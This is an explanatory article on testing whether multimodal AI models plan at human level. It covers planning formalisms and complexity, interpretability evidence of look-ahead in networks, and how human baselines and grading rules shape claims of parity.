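# Human-level planning in multimodal AI models: whether it can be reached, whether it is a step toward general intelligence, and how to test for it

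## The claim and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that leads from the present situation to a goal. In *EgoPlan-Bench* (2023), Yi Chen, Yuying Ge and colleagues presented a test of this ability for multimodal models, which are large language models that also take in images or video. They called human-level planning "a crucial milestone" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI system with the range of abilities that people have. They concluded that the models of the day were well short of human-level planning.

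Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim unchanged in the peer-reviewed version of *EgoPlan-Bench*, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in March 2026. Their reason is that planning is "a fundamental ability for making informed decisions in complex environments" and that a versatile assistant would need it.

The first figure of the 2023 paper gives an example from cooking. The model receives a video filmed from the cook's point of view, along with the goal of the task, and has to say what the cook should do next. GPT-4V, the model with image input that OpenAI offered in 2023, answered "Add yogurt to meat". This was the wrong step for this cook at that moment, although it would sound plausible to someone who hadn't watched the video, since many recipes put yogurt on meat. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise what is in view, keep track of what the cook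 has already done, and know enough about cooking to pick the next step.

### From video and text to an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the many layers of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that each layer transforms the data into something more abstract, and that a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most at that point. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. If x is the input and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is

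P(a₁, …, aₙ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A multiple-choice test can use this formula directly. The examiner computes the probability of each option and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. If a company does not disclose the probabilities, the examiner takes the option the model writes.

A multimodal model feeds pictures into the same process. In the design common in 2023, a separate network called a visual encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into vectors that the language model can handle. Developers train the connecting network on images paired with descriptions. A video usually enters as a series of still frames. The language model therefore doesn't receive what happened between frames or any detail the encoder failed to preserve, and better planning cannot recover that information.

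Any planning ability a multimodal model has comes from training, not from rules that programmers write. Training has two main stages. Pre-training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, using billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other content. Post-training then refines the result, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. A planner, by contrast, is a conventional program that follows explicit rules to search through possible actions for a plan.

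Many current models also reason before they answer, generating intermediate steps as text, sometimes at great length. This can help because, as the formula above shows, every token becomes part of the input for the next one. Later steps can therefore use the intermediate results already written, and a longer text means more computation on the same problem. For a cooking task, the model might list the finished steps, compare the options with the list and discard those that come too early. Developers strengthen this reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report* finds the largest gains in mathematics, coding and science. However, this reasoning works on what the model has already taken from the image. In one case from the appendix of *EgoPlan-Bench*, the model first wrote out the progress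 of the task and still misread the scene.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems. The score is often the share of tasks that a system gets right, and it means little without a baseline such as guessing, which earns about 25 percent on questions with four options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release often seem to overstate how well a system will work in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. It also calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic.

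Claiming that a model plans as well as people do requires a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Professional cooks and people who never cook would score differently on the yogurt question, as would people who saw the video once and people who could replay it as often as they liked. Although the title of *EgoPlan-Bench* includes "human-level planning", the paper reports no human score, so its results can be used to rank models against each other but not to compare them with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way of testing AI systems across the full range of human cognition, identifies the lack of robust comparisons with people as a weakness of existing efforts in general.

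The third term, harness, means the software that turns a model's output into actions. A language model by itself only produces output, usually text. To book a tennis court, for example, the harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model with the goal. The model writes an instruction to click at a certain place, and the harness performs the click and sends back a new picture. The harness may also keep the model's notes, since a long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a recent example of such a system. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes it operating browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, without needing a special connection to each program.

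Researchers also call the harness a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the part that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. A test of a model in a harness therefore tests both. The paper also argues that one cannot infer what a model will do in a harness from its answers to plain questions, because the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ. The paper is about safety and describes its evidence as preliminary, but the same argument applies to planning. A model that names the right next step in a kitchen video may still fail at a task that takes forty steps, and a better harness may enable it to succeed.

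### General intelligence

A workable definition of AGI is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of things people can. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be, how well the system must perform and how efficiently it must learn. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

The question has become topical because prominent people in the industry now say that AGI is already here. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached it (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar declaration (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither cited a test that would settle the question, and Brockman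 called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

### Four claims in one

The statement of 2023 combines four claims, and each of them could be true while the next is false:

1. Planning is a distinct ability, and a test can measure it.
2. "Human-level" has a definite meaning for this ability.
3. Multimodal models can reach that level.
4. Reaching it is evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

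Experiments that change one thing at a time can help show whether planning is a distinct ability. GPT-4V's wrong answer about the yogurt could have come from failing to recognise the food, losing track of the cook's progress or choosing poorly among the remaining steps. If an experimenter replaces the video with an accurate written description and the model still fails, poor recognition was not the only problem. If the experimenter replaces the kitchen with invented objects that obey stated rules, knowledge of recipes no longer helps. Comparing many models can also show whether scores on different planning tests rise and fall together, and more closely than they follow scores for general knowledge or image recognition. If they do, the word "planning" refers to some common ability. If they do not, a "planning score" is an average over unrelated skills, and the rest of the claim has little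 support.

Defining "human-level" requires choosing which people to compare a model with and on which tasks, then measuring how well those people perform and how much they agree with one another. Results about the model can't supply this definition. Agreement is the harder part, because ten competent cooks might watch the yogurt video and propose four different next steps, all of which lead to a decent meal. A scoring rule that accepts only one of those steps would measure how closely a model follows one cook, and a person who planned well in a different order could fail the test.

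If a multimodal model matches a sound human baseline on tasks it has not seen before, human-level planning is within reach for tasks of that type. A lower score shows only that this model, in this harness, fell short. Concluding that no multimodal model could reach human level would require an argument from how the models work, or at least a failure that persists while the models improve at everything else. A harness can also pass the problem to a conventional planner and return the planner's solution. Whether that result supports the claim depends on whether the claim is about the model itself or any system that contains one.

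The word "milestone" can have a weak or a strong meaning when applied to progress toward general intelligence. The weak meaning is that AGI requires human-level planning. This is nearly true by the definition above, since planning is one of the things people do, but it leaves open how much work would remain after a system reached that level. The strong meaning is that reaching human-level planning is evidence that the rest of general intelligence is closer too. An observation E supports a hypothesis H when P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H), and the support grows with the ratio between them. Here E is a human-level score on planning tests, and H is that the system has moved substantially closer to general intelligence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily a narrow system could earn the same score.

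A system can be very strong and still narrow. Chess programs look further ahead than any person but can only play chess. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow system, and treats the level of intelligence and its generality as two separate dimensions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, performance "is only as general as the task set", and when people define AGI by performance, whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks. High scores on a collection of planning problems would therefore be weaker evidence of general intelligence than transfer would be. To show transfer, models that improve at planning would also have to improve at work that the planning tests leave out and that nobody trained them to do.

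## What counts as planning

Researchers who build planners have an exact definition of a planning problem. It covers classical planning, the simplest case, in which the planner knows the starting state, the goal and the effect of every action exactly. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a benchmark of written planning problems, give the definition in its standard form. A problem P consists of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G:

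P = ⟨D, I, G⟩

The domain lists the actions available and the facts that can be true or false. Every action a comes with three sets of facts: preconditions pre(a), which must be true before anyone can carry the action out; add effects add(a), which the action makes true; and delete effects del(a), which it makes false. If a state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment, then action a is possible when s contains all of pre(a), and it leads to the state

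s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where the minus sign removes facts and ∪ adds them. A plan is valid if every action in it is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in G.

### A delivery from Paris to London

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate the definition with a delivery. In a slightly adapted version, a truck and a package are both in Paris, a road connects Paris and London, and the goal is to have the package in London. The domain has three kinds of action:

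| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package in a city | Truck and package are in that city | Package is in the truck | Package is in that city |
| Drive to the other city | Truck is in the first city | Truck is in the other city | Truck is in the first city |
| Unload the package in a city | Truck is in that city, package is in the truck | Package is in that city | Package is in the truck |

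At the start only two actions are possible, loading the package in Paris and driving to London. Loading first puts the package in the truck, driving then takes both to London, and unloading leaves the package there, which is the goal. The sequence "drive, load, unload" fails at its second step, because the truck is then in London and the package is still in Paris. A computer can check all of this mechanically, which is a large part of why classical problems are appealing as tests.

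The three-step plan is also the shortest possible, since the package has to be loaded, driven and unloaded. A driver who first went to London and back with an empty truck would need five steps, but the plan would be just as valid. In a toy-block problem reported by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on top of a red one and took six steps instead of the four it needed, because it first took the red block off another block unnecessarily. When actions have different costs, researchers call the plan with the lowest total cost optimal, and it may not be the shortest.

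### Why search grows so fast

A planner could solve the delivery by listing every state. The truck can be in two places and the package in three (Paris, London or the truck), which makes six states. With c cities, one truck and n packages, there are c × (c + 1)ⁿ states. Ten cities and ten packages give about 260 billion, and each additional package multiplies that by eleven. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first.

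No known shortcut works for every problem, and Bylander (1994) showed why one is unlikely. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, he proved that even deciding whether a classical problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

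Planning belongs to this class because a computer can establish that a plan exists without writing it all down. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow just over a billion states, and the only valid plan might pass through most of them. The computer tries each state as a possible midpoint, checks whether the first half of the plan is possible and then the second, and splits each half in the same way. After thirty rounds of halving, only single steps remain, so the computer needs to remember only about thirty states at a time. The computation could still take too long to be practical.

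"Complete" means that planning is at least as hard as anything else in the class. Bylander proved this by showing that any computation that fits in such a limited memory can be rewritten as a planning problem, with each possible move of the machine as an action. A fast method for all planning problems would thus be a fast method for everything in PSPACE. Computer scientists assume that no such method exists, although Bylander noted that nobody had proved it. The result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still starts from it.

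Much of the difficulty of planning comes from actions that can make facts false, because a planner may then have to undo something it has already achieved and redo it later. If actions could only make facts true, no plan would need more steps than there are facts.

The result concerns the worst case, and many problems are far easier. Anyone can rearrange toy blocks by putting them all on the table and building the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest way to rearrange them is much harder, and nobody has a fast method that always works. Bylander also concluded that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People therefore cannot be good at planning in general either, and "human-level" can only refer to the problems that people manage to solve, usually with plans that are good enough.

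### Dropping the assumptions

Outside puzzles, the assumptions of classical planning rarely hold. Suppose the dispatcher doesn't know whether the package is in Paris or Lyon. The planner has to keep track of every state that fits what it has seen, and ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 of them. Phoning the warehouse becomes a useful action, although it moves nothing, because it rules out some of these states. The plan also changes from a fixed sequence of actions to a rule such as "if the package is in Lyon, go there first".

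Effects can be uncertain too. Suppose the ferry to England sails with probability 0.7 and the tunnel is open with probability 0.9, independently of each other. A plan that relies on the ferry succeeds 70 percent of the time and one that relies on the tunnel 90 percent. A rule that tries the ferry and turns to the tunnel if the ferry is cancelled succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. In general, if V(s) is the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

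V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V is 1 once the goal is reached.

A planner may have to work out the goal itself. A customer who asks for "the usual delivery" expects the driver to know what that includes. If the driver gets this wrong, even a flawless plan won't give the customer what they want.

A planner also needs to break large goals into subgoals, such as getting customs papers, fuel and a free loading bay. This can greatly reduce the search. With three options at every step, a thirty-step problem has about 200 trillion possible sequences, while three separate ten-step problems have about 177,000 in total. The reduction depends on choosing subgoals that don't interfere with one another. Bylander found that even in very simple domains it is hard to pick the smallest set of subgoals, because one subgoal may serve several goals.

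Finally, the truck may break down halfway. Somebody then has to notice that the world no longer matches the plan, and repair the plan or make a new one from the current state. Valmeekam and colleagues test replanning separately from writing an initial plan.

Everyday human planning involves all of these complications, usually in a mild form. A person cooking for friends may not know whether there is cream in the fridge or whether the sauce will hold, has to guess what the guests would like, divides the work into dishes, and changes the menu if the onions burn. The cook rarely needs a plan that is provably the shortest or that has hundreds of steps. A classical problem on paper therefore isolates searching for a plan and keeping track of its steps, and leaves out much of what makes cooking the dinner difficult.

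### Recall, prediction, habit and motor control

Several other abilities, such as recalling a known procedure, can produce the same actions as planning. Valmeekam and colleagues built their benchmark because common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it already knows.

Predicting what a person will do next also differs from planning, even when both give the same answer. Prediction means finding the most probable action given what the person has done so far, while planning means finding one that leads to the goal. If a distracted cook is about to salt the soup a second time, the correct prediction is that the cook will add more salt, even though a good plan would leave it out.

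Psychologists have studied the border between planning and habit for decades. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes habit as a table of stored values that makes actions more likely if they brought rewards in the past. Using the table takes little computation, but it changes only after the agent has experienced new consequences. Planning uses a model of what each action leads to, which takes more computation but lets behaviour change at once. With repetition, planned behaviour becomes habit, and *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* treats this as a way of saving energy.

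An experiment called outcome devaluation can separate goal-directed action from habit, as *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* explains. Researchers train an animal to perform an action for a particular food and then let it eat that food until it is full. An animal that was acting to get the food soon stops, while one acting out of habit continues. However, Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, consider the two likely to be ends of a spectrum. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* adds that behaviour consistent with planning can also come from working memory or from repeating earlier choices.

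Motor control works at a finer scale than planning. "Pick up the cup" is a single action in a kitchen plan, but carrying it out requires continual small corrections to the position and force of the fingers, so a robot with a valid plan can still drop the cup.

The idea behind devaluation is to change the goal or the situation and see whether the action changes too, and it also helps with harder cases. A cook who recites a recipe is recalling somebody else's plan. But if a guest can't eat eggs, the cook has to work out what the eggs were for and what could replace them, which is planning even if it takes two seconds.

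It is harder to tell whether a chess master who moves at once is planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can judge many positions without calculating ahead. But a practised player might also calculate very quickly. A better test than speed is a position that looks familiar but in which one displaced piece makes the usual move a mistake.

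A model may also have seen the same puzzle in training. Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems and replaced every name in them with random strings. The reasoning text of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that it still recognised four of the eight types of puzzle from their structure, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. It never recognised the other four types, but it solved only seven fewer of those problems than it did with meaningful names, so remembered puzzles can't explain most of its success on them. For toy-block puzzles, it often used the familiar method of unstacking everything first. It was recalling a method and applying it to an arrangement it had not seen. Whether that counts as planning depends on whether the definition requires comparing alternatives.

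### Results or an inner process

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) argued that planning should be judged by its results. They asked whether a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly should be excluded from the definition only because it contains no explicit search. They proposed three signs of planning in behaviour: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think. They then trained a network to play Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game and no search routine. It solved 99 percent of the test levels, and it solved more when it had extra computing steps before its first move.

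Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, replied that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them guide actions. They examined a Sokoban network of the same design with probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal numbers. The probes showed where the network was going to push each box. In some levels the network dropped an attractive route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When the researchers altered the internal plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. This agent therefore counts as a planner under either definition.

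Different definitions of planning can classify the same chess program differently. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, with its external search switched off, so the network chose each move in a single pass. They selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy, and disturbing the information stored on that move's target square made the network much less likely to find the right first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and of alternative lines of play, though both varied greatly with the position.

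But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the network's middle layers but was replaced by another move in the final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play overrode it. When the researchers weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. A network can therefore look ahead and still choose a bad move. A table of memorised answers can give good moves without looking ahead, but it fails on any problem it does not contain.

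Researchers have to judge claims about human-level planning by results, because results are what they can compare between people and models. Evidence about the planning process is also useful because it helps to predict whether good results will carry over to untested problems.

### Looking ahead inside language models

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might seem unable to prepare for a much later word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that its researchers expected to find little forethought when they looked at how Claude writes rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

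To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute breaks the model's internal activity into 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or word. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, the line ended in "habit" and the words leading up to it also changed. When they inserted a planned word into the model's internal activity, in tests on a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended in that word 70 percent of the time.

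This is good evidence that a word chosen in advance sometimes shapes a line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't say whether the model had no plan in the others or their tool missed it. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model it relies on captures the original imperfectly. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the model is proprietary.

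Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Gemma also found a rhyme, "habit", but the features for that word began to affect its output only at the last moment, so the researchers classed the result as improvisation. When the same model wrote code, it planned in some places and improvised in others.

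Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights and concluded that planning is universal among them. They shifted each model's internal activity at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet towards a different rhyme, and the second line usually ended with that rhyme. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply the missing final word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line were already leading to that rhyme.

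Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more cautious about Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. The 14-billion-weight model met this standard in a simple case. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it already represented "accountant" internally. In couplets, the researchers could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the rewritten line didn't lead up to that rhyme any better than the original line did.

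Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that a model uses whatever information is present in it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the larger models of three families. When they replaced that state with one from a different poem, only Gemma-3-27B's rhyme changed much. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote.

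Even the clearest of these cases shows only limited planning. The model holds a target word and writes towards it, which satisfies two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions. But none of the rhyme experiments shows a model comparing several routes by their predicted consequences. How far ahead a model's internal computation reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this computation related mainly to the next few tokens when models generated text from a formal grammar, and to tokens much further ahead when they had to find a path.

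## What "human-level" means when a task has many good answers

Signs of look-ahead inside a network are evidence that a model plans, but they don't show whether it plans as well as people do. That comparison requires a human baseline, and whoever collects one has to decide which people to test and under what conditions, what to measure, which statistic to report, and how consistently a person or a model has to succeed. The term "human-level" doesn't specify these choices, and the same model can pass or fail depending on them.

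### Five choices

The people an AI is compared with could be members of the public, people with some training in the task, or experts. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, chose experts, taking AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. A definition that requires only the proficiency of a well-educated adult sets a much lower standard than Mollick's for planning a hospital's operating schedule, but about the same standard for planning a week's shopping.

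Results from a computer game show how much can depend on this choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long run of fights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17 percent and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20 percent, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. Both models are far below the best players, but a sample of ordinary players would win less often, and GPT-6 Astra might match them.

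The conditions include time, tools, practice and pay. Someone planning a trip through three cities will do better with an evening and a web browser than with ten minutes and a sheet of paper. Practice is harder to equalise, because a model may have trained on thousands of similar problems while the person is seeing their first. A volunteer has less reason to check a plan for mistakes than someone who earns a bonus for getting it right. For the model, the main conditions are the harness and the amount of reasoning the examiner allows.

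The examiner can measure success, efficiency or cost. Suppose a dispatcher and a model both plan routes that get every package to the right city, but the model's truck drives twice as far. Both plans succeed, but the dispatcher's is more efficient. If the dispatcher's plan took an hour of paid work and the model's cost a few cents to produce, the model's may still be cheaper overall, even with the extra fuel.

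Consistency matters because two systems with the same average can behave differently. Suppose model A always solves the same seven tasks out of ten, while model B has a 70 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both average 70 percent. If each model attempts every task three times, A succeeds all three times on seven tasks, while B does so on about three and a half on average (10 × 0.7³). But if one success in three is enough, A still passes seven tasks and B passes almost all ten. People also vary between attempts, so an examiner who requires three successes out of three from a model should require the same of people.

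### Ten people and ten tasks

Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on which statistic sets the human level. Suppose ten people each attempt the same ten tasks, and exactly four of them solve each task. The average person scores 40 percent, so an examiner could set the human level there. The examiner could also truthfully say that humans can solve every task, and set it at 100 percent. A model that solves seven tasks is above human level by the first measure and below it by the second.

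These numbers don't determine how the median person or the best person did, because that depends on who solved what. Here are two groups that both fit the description:

| Human reference | Four people solve everything, six solve nothing | Everyone solves four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40% | 40% |
| Median score | 0% | 40% |
| Best person's score | 100% | 40% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 100% | 100% |
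| Tasks that most people solved | 0% | 0% |

The model's score of 70 percent is lower than the scores of four people in the first group and higher than everyone's in the second. Nobody in the second group scores close to 100 percent. A hypothetical team would score 100 percent if each task went to a member who could solve it, but the examiner can only make those assignments after seeing the answers.

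The "someone solved it" figure also rises with the number of people tested. If each person has a chance q of solving a task, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a hard task with q = 0.1, this comes to 65 percent with ten people and 99.5 percent with fifty. The examiner could therefore raise the human level by testing more people, even if nobody got better at the task. Giving the model as many attempts as there were people would be fairer but still not quite equal, because the model may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, while ten people would make different ones.

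If one person has solved a task, that shows the task is possible and its instructions make sense, but not how a typical person would do. A percentile shows more precisely where a system stands among people, which is why *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, uses percentiles. The examiner should choose the statistic before seeing the model's score. The human baseline can change even within one benchmark, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

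### What researchers report about their human baselines

Readers often can't tell which choices a benchmark's makers made. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people perform on questions about images, audited 101 reports on multimodal benchmarks. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source. Of the reports, 52 give no human baseline. Of the 49 that do, 47 give a score, but only one states a time limit for the people and only one states their screen resolution.

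Screen resolution matters because someone who can't read a small label in an image will fail a question about it however well they reason. The missing time limits are a more serious problem for planning. Without them, a reader doesn't know whether people had thirty seconds or several hours, and a model that "exceeds human performance" may only have beaten people who had too little time to plan.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, offers a remedy. It requires developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These requirements are not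 specific to biology and would suit a planning test equally well.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which was then new, and found noticeable gaps. Across the industry, the weakest areas included example test questions and details of how the testers had got the models to perform. So the test conditions can be unclear on the model's side of the comparison too.

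### Grading plans without an answer key

A good human baseline is of little use if the examiner can't tell a good plan from a bad one. For example, hundreds of menus would work for a dinner for eight guests with a budget of £80, one oven, one guest who can't eat eggs, and food on the table at eight o'clock. There are five main ways to grade a plan for one of these menus.

**Checking by program.** The examiner writes the requirements as rules, and a program adds up the prices, checks for eggs and makes sure no two dishes need the oven at different temperatures at the same time. This extends the mechanical check for classical problems. The program accepts any plan that meets the rules, however unusual, and gives the same result every time. But it can't catch a requirement that nobody wrote down, so eight plates of plain rice would pass. People can still disagree about the rules, for example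 whether serving at ten past eight counts as a failure.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho argues that this limits benchmarks in general. Benchmark makers want tests they can run quickly and often, which restricts them to "clean" tasks with definite answers. This restriction is one source of the evaluation gap between test results and performance on practical work.

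An examiner can **run the plan and score the outcome**. For a dinner plan, somebody cooks the meal, and the examiner checks whether it was ready on time and whether the guests ate it. Epoch AI's Slay the Spire test works this way, scoring only whether the model wins. The method catches problems that no rule covers, but the outcome also depends on luck and on the skill of whoever carries out the plan, so a careless plan can succeed and a sound one can fail because the oven breaks.

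Repetition reduces the effect of luck, though it takes a lot of it. Take the two win rates at the game's hardest difficulty, 20 and 17 percent. If each model had played 100 runs, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be

√((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 100) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. Each model would need more than 1,300 runs before a gap of three points was twice its standard error. Nobody can repeat a wedding or a house move 1,300 times, and some plans are too dangerous to try even once. People may also want different outcomes: the host may care most about the bill, and the guests about the food.

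**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. For the dinner, the criteria might include a main course without eggs, a shopping list that fits the budget and a schedule that leaves time for the meat to rest. Rubrics can be long. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a life sciences research benchmark whose tasks have an average of 25 criteria each, for a total of 19,020.

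A model's score depends heavily on how the marks for each criterion are combined. One option is to average the share of criteria its plans meet. A stricter option is to count a plan as successful only if it meets all the criteria that matter. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a benchmark of 405 tasks drawn from messages, notes and records of everyday life, with 5,348 criteria, or about 13 per task. Its main score is the share of tasks solved. Suppose a model meets each of 13 criteria with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its average is 95 percent, but it meets all 13 only 0.95¹³ of the time, or 51 percent. Averaging can also hide a serious failure, because a dinner plan that meets 12 of 13 criteria scores 92 percent even if its one failure puts a guest with an egg allergy in hospital.

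Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, handled this by ranking the criteria. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, Upwork took 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A model completed a job only if it met every critical and important criterion. Minor omissions therefore no longer count as much as major ones, but the experts must agree on which criteria are critical.

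Rubrics miss whatever their writers didn't foresee, and a rubric based on one expert's solution can penalise a different solution that is just as good. Graders can also disagree about which criteria to include and whether a plan meets them. Benchmark designers can avoid this disagreement by leaving out the tasks that cause it. OpenAI based its reviews of LifeSciBench tasks on a checkable answer or at least 90 percent agreement among reviewers in the field, and Upwork excluded open-ended and complex jobs. Both decisions make the scores more dependable, but they also remove many of the tasks with several good answers, which are the ones that make "human-level planning" hard to define.

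In a **blind comparison by experts**, the examiner shows an experienced cook two plans, one by a person and one by a model, without saying which is which, and asks which one the cook prefers. Nobody has to list in advance what makes a plan good. OpenAI's *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, relies on experts to say which output they prefer and to justify each preference in writing.

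In a comparison like this, 50 percent is the natural mark for parity with people, but graders who can't tell the difference also produce 50 percent. Let p be the share of pairs in which the model's plan really is better, and let g be the share of judgements that are guesses. The model then wins

(1 − g) × p + g / 2

of the comparisons. If the model is better in only 20 percent of pairs and the experts guess half the time, it wins 35 percent. The more the graders guess, the closer any model gets to "human-level", so a claim of parity needs evidence that the graders could recognise a better plan when they saw one. A preference is also relative. If both dinners would be ready at midnight, one of them still wins.

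Ho wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, but that the economic effects of AI remained muted. He attributes this to the benchmark's tasks being cleaner than real work. Slow adoption by companies could also explain the muted effects, so they don't prove that the comparison with experts was unsound. But they do show that matching experts on well-specified tasks is not enough to predict what happens in a workplace.

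**Acceptance by an employer or client** tests whether the person who needs the plan would use it. Ho applied this standard to three of his own tasks. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, and Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to start from scratch. The draft might still have scored respectably on a rubric, because few of the errors were serious on their own.

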